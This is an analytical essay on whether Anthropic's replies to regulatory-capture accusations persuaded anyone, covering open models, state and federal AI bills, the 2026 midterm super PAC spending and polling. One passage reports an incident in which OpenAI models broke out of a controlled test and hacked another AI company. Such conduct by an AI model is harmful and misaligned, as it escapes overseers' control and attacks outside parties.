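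Closed models could give some warning of what open models will be able to do. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. Erickson, writing in Townhall in September 2026, put the gap at about four months. If evaluators find that a closed model can help someone build a weapon, they have roughly that long before an open model can do the same, which they could use to test possible safeguards, or to prepare defences if a release is inevitable.

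Under this arrangement, closed laboratories would supply much of the evidence for restricting their competitors. Anthropic might report a danger honestly and still profit from the government's response. Independent researchers would need enough access to check the company's findings, and the government would have to judge open models by tests of those models, not tests of Claude.

A restriction in one country might also achieve little. If a Chinese company publishes a model with the same abilities, an American rule would hurt American developers without keeping the technology from anyone. Advocates of a limit therefore have to explain how they would deal with foreign models, and by 2026 that question had become a large part of the argument.

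### Open models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic both restricted access to some frontier models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that the restrictions showed how much power both had over what other people could do with AI. Developers complained that they had built products on closed models such as Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company withdrew soon after its release. Many became more interested in open models as a result, according to Palazzolo's *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*.

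Those restrictions made open models more attractive, the opposite of what LeCun feared. A customer who leaves Claude because they might lose access to it will probably prefer a model that nobody can take away. The restrictions also gave closed laboratories a stronger commercial reason to want similar limits on open models.

LeCun kept making his case, including in a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes the speech with approval. Meanwhile, executives at several technology companies were privately preparing an argument for open models to present to the White House. Techdirt reports that they feared restrictions could leave other laboratories permanently behind the top AI start-ups. Several of these companies made open models or sold hardware to businesses that used them, so they too would profit from the policy they wanted.

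On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. He persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Google and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and LeCun had accused their leaders in 2023, so their public support for open models fits poorly with his original theory.

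Anthropic did not sign. In a statement published three days later, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, it said it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Nothing in its record on SB 1047 or SB 53 contradicts this. But in the same statement, Amodei asked for three things short of a ban that could still hurt open developers.

The first was mandatory safety testing. If the tests only produced information, an open developer could still publish its model afterward. If the government could block models that failed, the effect on open models would depend heavily on how they were judged. Testers might assume, realistically, that users will remove an open model's safeguards, and then fail it for abilities they would allow in a closed model. That could keep the most capable open models off the market.

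Amodei also wanted tighter controls on the chips that China uses to develop powerful open-weight models, and a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets a developer copy some of the stronger model's abilities cheaply. Anthropic would benefit directly from stopping competitors from distilling Claude. It also has a security argument, because a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Huang had a commercial interest too, since Nvidia makes the chips.

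This is better evidence for the accusers than anything Anthropic had said about open models in 2025. It shows that the company wanted policies that would weaken some of its open competitors, but not that it wanted to eliminate open models. Amodei's concern about Chinese AI was also not new. Anthropic had already urged Trump to keep controls on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, while it was trying to improve its relations with the White House.

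The accusers sometimes went further than the proposals justified. In August, Mowshowitz complained in *AI #179 Part 2* that people were attacking a bill on catastrophic risks for "killing open source". The bill's defenders had replied that it put no restrictions on open models in practice and imposed expensive requirements on closed laboratories. If that was true, the bill would have helped open developers compete. Mowshowitz said he had not yet read the bill, so his account does not settle the matter.

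Erickson argued in September that Meta had the most to lose from a hypothetical federal approval process based on model size, because Anthropic and OpenAI could neither buy Meta's open models nor outspend the company. In an essay that month, Amodei had asked Congress to require transparency and outside audits. An open developer could accept both and still publish its weights. A federal agency with the power to refuse approval would be much closer to what LeCun had warned about in 2023.

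## Whom the replies persuaded

Anthropic and its defenders made most of their replies in the two weeks after Sacks's post of 14 October 2025. By the end of 2026, the White House and several leading senators had moved towards government testing of AI models, and voters had grown more worried about AI. If the replies persuaded any of these people, they should have changed position after hearing a reply, on the point it addressed, and without a more obvious cause such as a dangerous new model. None of these changes clearly meets all three conditions.

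### What Sacks said about SB 53

Sacks looked like a possible convert, because Mowshowitz reported that he had praised SB 53 as a candidate for a national framework the week before his post. The closest match to that praise is an All-In episode from early October 2025. In Speak AI's machine-made transcript, *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, Sacks calls the law less burdensome than SB 1047 and says that if safety reporting were all it involved, it would be "a bunch of red tape and it wouldn't be so bad". The trade publication MeriTalk also reported that he did not think the bill was bad by itself.

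Sacks was tolerating the law more than praising it, and the rest of the passage is hostile. He called the law "the camel's nose under the tent" and said Wiener and his allies had 17 more AI bills they wanted to pass. He warned that fifty separate reporting regimes would be "a trap for startups". If Mowshowitz meant this remark, he overstated it, and Sacks did not contradict himself. Sacks thought a mild law would become a burden once fifty states had each written their own version.

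Sacks complained of a "regulatory frenzy" in that episode, before Clark published his essay. His main example was Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which he thought would force developers to build "a new DEI layer" into their models. That law concerns decisions such as who gets a mortgage, not catastrophic risk, and he did not connect it to Anthropic.

Sacks's argument hardly changed after the replies. In December 2025 he defended Trump's plan for a single national rulebook as "a question of jurisdiction" and not an "AI amnesty", according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025). He also said that "50 different states running in 50 different directions" would be hard on small companies, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). Clark had told him that SB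 53 protected startups with a threshold, but Sacks kept objecting to the patchwork of state laws, which a threshold in one state does not resolve.

### The accusation grows in 2026

In July 2026, Sacks said that treating Chinese open models as products of stolen intellectual property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he named two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5. This argument was better than the one in his 2025 post because it was more specific, identifying a policy and the firms it might hurt.

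The clearest test of the threshold reply came in August, when Amodei repeated it and Sacks responded. The investor Gavin Baker had claimed on All-In that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that he had said so. Amodei then posted a long defence on X, which Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. He wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it favoured exempted companies with low revenue or training costs, or applied only to the most capable models.

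Kahn reports that Sacks answered by warning of delay. He said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He argued that models would wait in line for testing and that China would not impose the same constraints on itself. On All-In that month he also attacked a proposal for a body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said that Amodei and Hassabis were behind it and that its claim to be self-regulating was "a total fig leaf". Benzinga (2026) reports that he also worried that voluntary standards could become law and then bind open and closed models alike, despite their technical differences.

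A queue could be a serious problem, but a different one from capture. If only the most capable models have to wait, the delay affects Anthropic and OpenAI first, and a competitor just behind them gains time to catch up. Sacks nevertheless predicted that the system would become "pure regulatory capture". For that to happen, the wait would have to hurt challengers more than the leaders. It could if the regulator kept extending the tests to weaker models, or if a challenger with one product ran out of money while waiting. Sacks made neither argument in these remarks and did not explain why Amodei's exemptions would fail.

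He came closest to changing his mind in September, after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and Altman agreed with it. His post in reply, reproduced in Townhall (2026), began with "go ahead" and said that the two companies held a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. He admitted that he could not see what they saw in their labs, and said he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough. In May 2025 he had said there was "simply no evidence" for fears on that scale.

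Nothing in the post suggests that Anthropic's replies caused this concession. Sacks referred instead to the Hugging Face episode of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked another AI company. After that, he wrote, it was "simply good business" to trade some power for reliability. He also extended his original accusation to OpenAI, writing that the two companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down voluntarily, but that if they insisted on their preferred regulations first, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

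This test is flawed because the companies had a good reason to ask for permission to slow down together. Sacks told them to "agree not to build" superintelligence, and in the same post he mocked their wish for relief from antitrust law, which restricts such agreements between dominant companies to hold back a product. Either company could slow down alone, though it would risk losing customers to the other. Anthropic had done some of this by the end of November, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

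In the same post, Amodei asked for much more than he had in 2025. According to Hot Air's summary, companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, the government or organisations it licenses would test models, and the government could block a model's training or release. Amodei also wanted a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build more capable AI. Clark had defended SB 53 as a lightweight transparency law only fourteen months earlier.

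Sacks's "camel's nose" remark was therefore a good forecast of what Anthropic would ask for, and his side had little reason to take it back. The forecast's accuracy does not show that Anthropic planned this from the start, because AI systems had become much more dangerous in the meantime, and a company could honestly want stronger rules for stronger models. But anyone who had taken the 2025 replies as a promise that Anthropic would want only light rules now had reason to feel misled.

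### Leicht on why safety advocates were the target

A rebuttal works best on someone who made an accusation because they thought the evidence supported it. In the autumn of 2025, Leicht suggested another reason for Sacks's attacks on safety advocates. Leicht thought people had underrated the fact that the Republican Party contained no effective altruists and no "AI safety senators", so Sacks could attack safety advocates without offending anyone in his own coalition. If Sacks had been equally dismissive of people worried about jobs or children's mental health, powerful Republican legislators would have turned on him.

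Leicht's explanation depends on the weakness he saw in the "tech right", the technology investors and executives allied with Trump. They brought the president expertise, business connections and money, but few voters. The Christian right can offer a party votes in states it needs to win, whereas software engineers are few and live mostly in California. The tech right therefore did best on issues the public ignored, and looked for enemies outside the party.

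Leicht is guessing about motives, as Sacks was about Clark, but his guess fits some of what happened later. By November 2026, Republican senators were helping to write an AI safety bill, and Sacks was directing his warnings at Democrats. On All-In, he predicted that they would create a federal department to approve frontier models and end up with "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). But Democrats had just won Congress, so he would have had reason to talk about them anyway. If Leicht is even partly right, better evidence about revenue thresholds was unlikely to end the attacks.

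### The administration turns to testing

For about six months after the replies, the Trump administration kept resisting state rules of the kind that Anthropic had defended as harmless to startups. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI, though SB 53 still took effect on 1 January. In April 2026, Trump officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency, according to an Axios report cited by Platformer.

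In May, the White House began discussing an executive order that might create a formal government review of new AI models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. This was a sharp reversal for Trump, who had revoked Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term.

Platformer attributes it to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a national security risk. The timing supports this explanation, since nothing new had happened in the argument about regulatory capture that spring, while Mythos was new and the officials' concerns were specifically about it. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to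 search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, so the government did not have to rely on Anthropic's description of the model.

Safety advocates may still deserve some indirect credit. The center that would run the reviews was the former US AI Safety Institute, which the administration had kept under a new name. Advocates had spent years promoting institutes of this kind, so one was already available when Mythos led officials to want testing.

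The policy change also addressed only part of the accusation. By reviewing models, officials accepted that some of the dangers were real, which weakens the claim that Anthropic had invented them. But they did not accept that Anthropic's preferred laws were fair to its competitors. A person can believe both that a model is dangerous and that its maker wants to profit from the rules, which is roughly what Sacks wrote in September.

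Relations with Anthropic did not improve much either. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It said it had received about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, according to Freedom Bunker's November article. Sacks defended the administration and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court". A company that had captured its regulator would be unlikely to lose its two best models in an afternoon, so this is strong evidence that Anthropic had not captured the federal government by mid-2026, though it could still have been trying.

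The administration's September agreement with AI companies was voluntary. Officials had accepted testing but not the binding federal rules that Anthropic wanted.

### Legislators and the law they copied

The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws three months before Sacks's post, so the replies could not have affected that vote. MeriTalk reports that Sacks called the moratorium well-intentioned but thought Republicans had not wanted to be seen helping "Big Tech", which he accused of censoring them during the pandemic. The same suspicion of large technology companies that makes the capture accusation attractive to Republicans counted against Sacks's own policy in this case.

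The best evidence that the argument for size thresholds persuaded anyone is that New York and Illinois both adopted California's revenue threshold in the months after the replies. But the replies may not have been the reason. New York already had a working statute to copy, and companies wanted matching rules. Legislators could have liked the threshold in California's SB 53 without knowing that Sacks and Clark had argued about it.

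The law had also impressed at least one person on the other side, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had been a key figure in the campaign for a moratorium. He called SB 53 and its New York counterpart "technically sophisticated" and thought the drafters mostly understood what AI developers are able to do. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) also reports that Wiener asked Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies in writing for their views in July 2025, and that most executives then stayed neutral. Careful drafting and early consultation seem to have done more to win people over than the later quarrel on X.

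Safety advocates disagreed about whether SB 53 should become national law. In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against it in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), objecting that the law lacked verification and quoting Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough". Wiener said in February 2026 that it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If these groups had been coordinating as one operation, they would probably have agreed on whether to take their main victory nationwide.

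Congress moved further than the states in 2026. Before the November election, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating an AI bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Freedom Bunker, relaying Reuters, reports that the negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, and to let companies challenge such a decision in federal court. In 2025 Cruz had been negotiating how long to bar the states from regulating AI. In the House, a Democrat and a Republican filed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Homeland Security secretary suspend or shut down AI products.

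Anthropic may have influenced some of this. Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team, said the company had promoted its framework for months and given draft text to a small number of congressional offices. Its draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. The Senate negotiators' idea was similar, except that the government could apparently act first and leave the company to sue. The similarity does not prove influence, and senators had their own reasons to act after Mythos and the Hugging Face attack. If Anthropic did persuade them that a rule was needed, that does not mean it convinced them that its motives were pure. An accuser would see such successful lobbying as the first half of regulatory capture.

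### AI money in the 2026 elections

Voters could respond to both sides in the 2026 elections, though most were probably not thinking about regulatory capture. Leading the Future, the super PAC network funded by Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation that would override state laws. Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

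Several of the most informative races involved people who had written state AI laws or candidates on whom the networks had spent heavily:

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
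| California House seat | Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First backed Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law | Rutinel won |
| South Carolina Senate | Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $590,428 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
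| Florida governor | Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds | Donalds won, but he also came out in favour of state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed |

The figures for New York, South Carolina and Montana come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The sum for Wiener comes from *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (UA.News), and the other figures come from NDTV Profit.

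Bores's defeat was Leading the Future's greatest success. He had helped write New York's RAISE Act, and the network may have shown other legislators that sponsoring such a law could hurt them politically. But Lasher, who won the primary, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First, with money from Anthropic, outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, and Bores still lost.

Both sides claimed victory after the general election. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, or 85%, against ten of Public First's 17, or 59%. Two of Leading the Future's races had yet to be called. These rates are weak evidence of persuasion because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this problem with figures for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Its candidates won all 74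 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The two AI networks also avoided most of the close contests. They spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge's (2026) analysis of federal records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) repeats the figures and Sledge's explanation that the industry held back once it understood how the public felt about AI and data centres.

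In 2025 Leicht had doubted that Leading the Future could repeat Fairshake's success. Few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians lost nothing by yielding to its donors. But voters were starting to care about AI, and a candidate could gain support by announcing that technology billionaires were attacking him. The results mostly support Leicht's view, although Bores's primary defeat shows that the money could still beat a candidate.

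The super PAC also lost some of its own supporters. Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. The investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. These supporters turned against the accusers' political methods, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's explanation of revenue thresholds had changed their minds.

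Democrats won both houses of Congress, but they had many other advantages that year. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success to anger about data centres, and Stan reports that voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills has not taken a side on whether Anthropic wants to exclude its competitors. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats campaigning against the technology industry in general, which is not an endorsement of a company as large as Anthropic.

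### Commentators on the right and left

Albergotti rejected the accusation more clearly than any other commentator in 2025, but Anthropic's main reply was not what persuaded him. He had already judged Clark and Amodei sincere on 17 October, four days before Amodei's statement.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, took Amodei's side in August 2026. He pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He granted that large chains probably find compliance easier and have more lobbying power, but thought the public was better off with food safety rules than without them. This is a better answer to Sacks than a defence of Anthropic's sincerity, because Kahn weighs the benefit of regulation against the possibility that it gives large companies some advantage. But restaurants do not have to submit each new dish to an inspector before serving it, so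 the comparison works less well for the approval system that Sacks feared.

On the right, the accusation was at least as common after a year of replies. Erickson repeated it in Townhall in September 2026, comparing AI with the airline industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier. He also noticed that Amodei's essay on pacing did not mention product liability. Audits are a fixed cost, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. He argued that Anthropic would therefore gain if Congress chose audits over liability.

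That is one of the better arguments any accuser made in 2026, but it needs evidence that Amodei wanted audits in place of liability. Cimino said Anthropic's draft bill preserved the states' common law on liability, which suggests the company would accept both. Erickson also wrote that if approval depended on a model's size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not. Under the state laws Anthropic had supported, a company below the threshold is exempt from the main duties. Erickson might have had a different kind of law in mind, but he did not address the exemptions Anthropic had been describing for a year.

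Anthropic's stock market listing gave the accusers new material. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, wrote that the company had not reached a value of about $1.5 trillion "simply by out-innovating its rivals". He cited its support for limits on chip exports and its hiring of former Biden officials. In December, Hot Air described safety organisations as a web of institutions controlled by Anthropic and its associates. That exaggerates the control, but the financial ties were larger and better documented than in 2025, which strengthened the accusers' case on funding.

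Some writers on the left were also suspicious. In September, The New Republic ran Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) under the label "Regulatory capture". Its subheading called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, and urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Although Noah wanted regulation and Sacks wanted less of it, both distrusted laws designed by the leading companies. Exempting startups would do little to reassure critics who worry that companies will write weak rules for themselves.

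Mowshowitz, who had been among Anthropic's fiercest defenders in 2025, moved away from the company for a similar reason. In the autumn of 2026, his *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* attacked the company's leaked proposal for a federal law. Cimino had replied that Anthropic wanted to override state laws only in a narrow, "scalpel-like" way, and only in exchange for a very strong national standard. Mowshowitz thought the standard in the draft was far too weak. He did not adopt Sacks's theory, but he no longer trusted Anthropic to ask for the right law. The company had not won over any of its main accusers either.

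### What the public thought

Americans wanted AI regulation before Sacks and Clark argued about it. In October 2025, Mowshowitz discussed polling in which large majorities of every group wanted AI companies to be liable for many kinds of harm. Respondents even wanted chatbots to meet professional standards when giving advice. This was stricter than what Mowshowitz, one of the best-known safety advocates, wanted, and he opposed it, thinking it might destroy the product. The polls showed almost no difference between the parties.

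Opinion was still negative a year later. NDTV Profit reported that in NBC's exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. It attributed the growing concern to data centres and a series of cyberattacks that used AI. Exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* found that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. But HR NEWS reported just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both can be true, because a voter can call AI a major factor when asked about it and still rank prices or immigration higher.

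None of these questions measures whether people believe the capture accusation. A voter who thinks AI is harmful might support SB 53 and still distrust Anthropic, which endorsed it. Amodei seemed to recognise this in August, when he called the public's attitude "a crisis of trust" and said a marketing campaign would not fix it. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. If he was right about trust, voters may discount even accurate replies from Anthropic.

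An experiment could directly measure whether the replies persuade voters. Researchers could randomly assign voters to four groups and give them all the same neutral description of SB 53. The first group would read nothing else. The second would also learn that Anthropic supported the law, the third would learn this and read Sacks's accusation, and the fourth would read all of that plus the reply about exemptions for startups. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the accusation lowers support for the law, and comparing the third and fourth would show how much of that support the reply restores. If about half of voters support the law, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per group, or about 6,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. A second version could attribute the reply to an independent lawyer instead of Anthropic, to test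 whether voters object to the argument or to the company making it.
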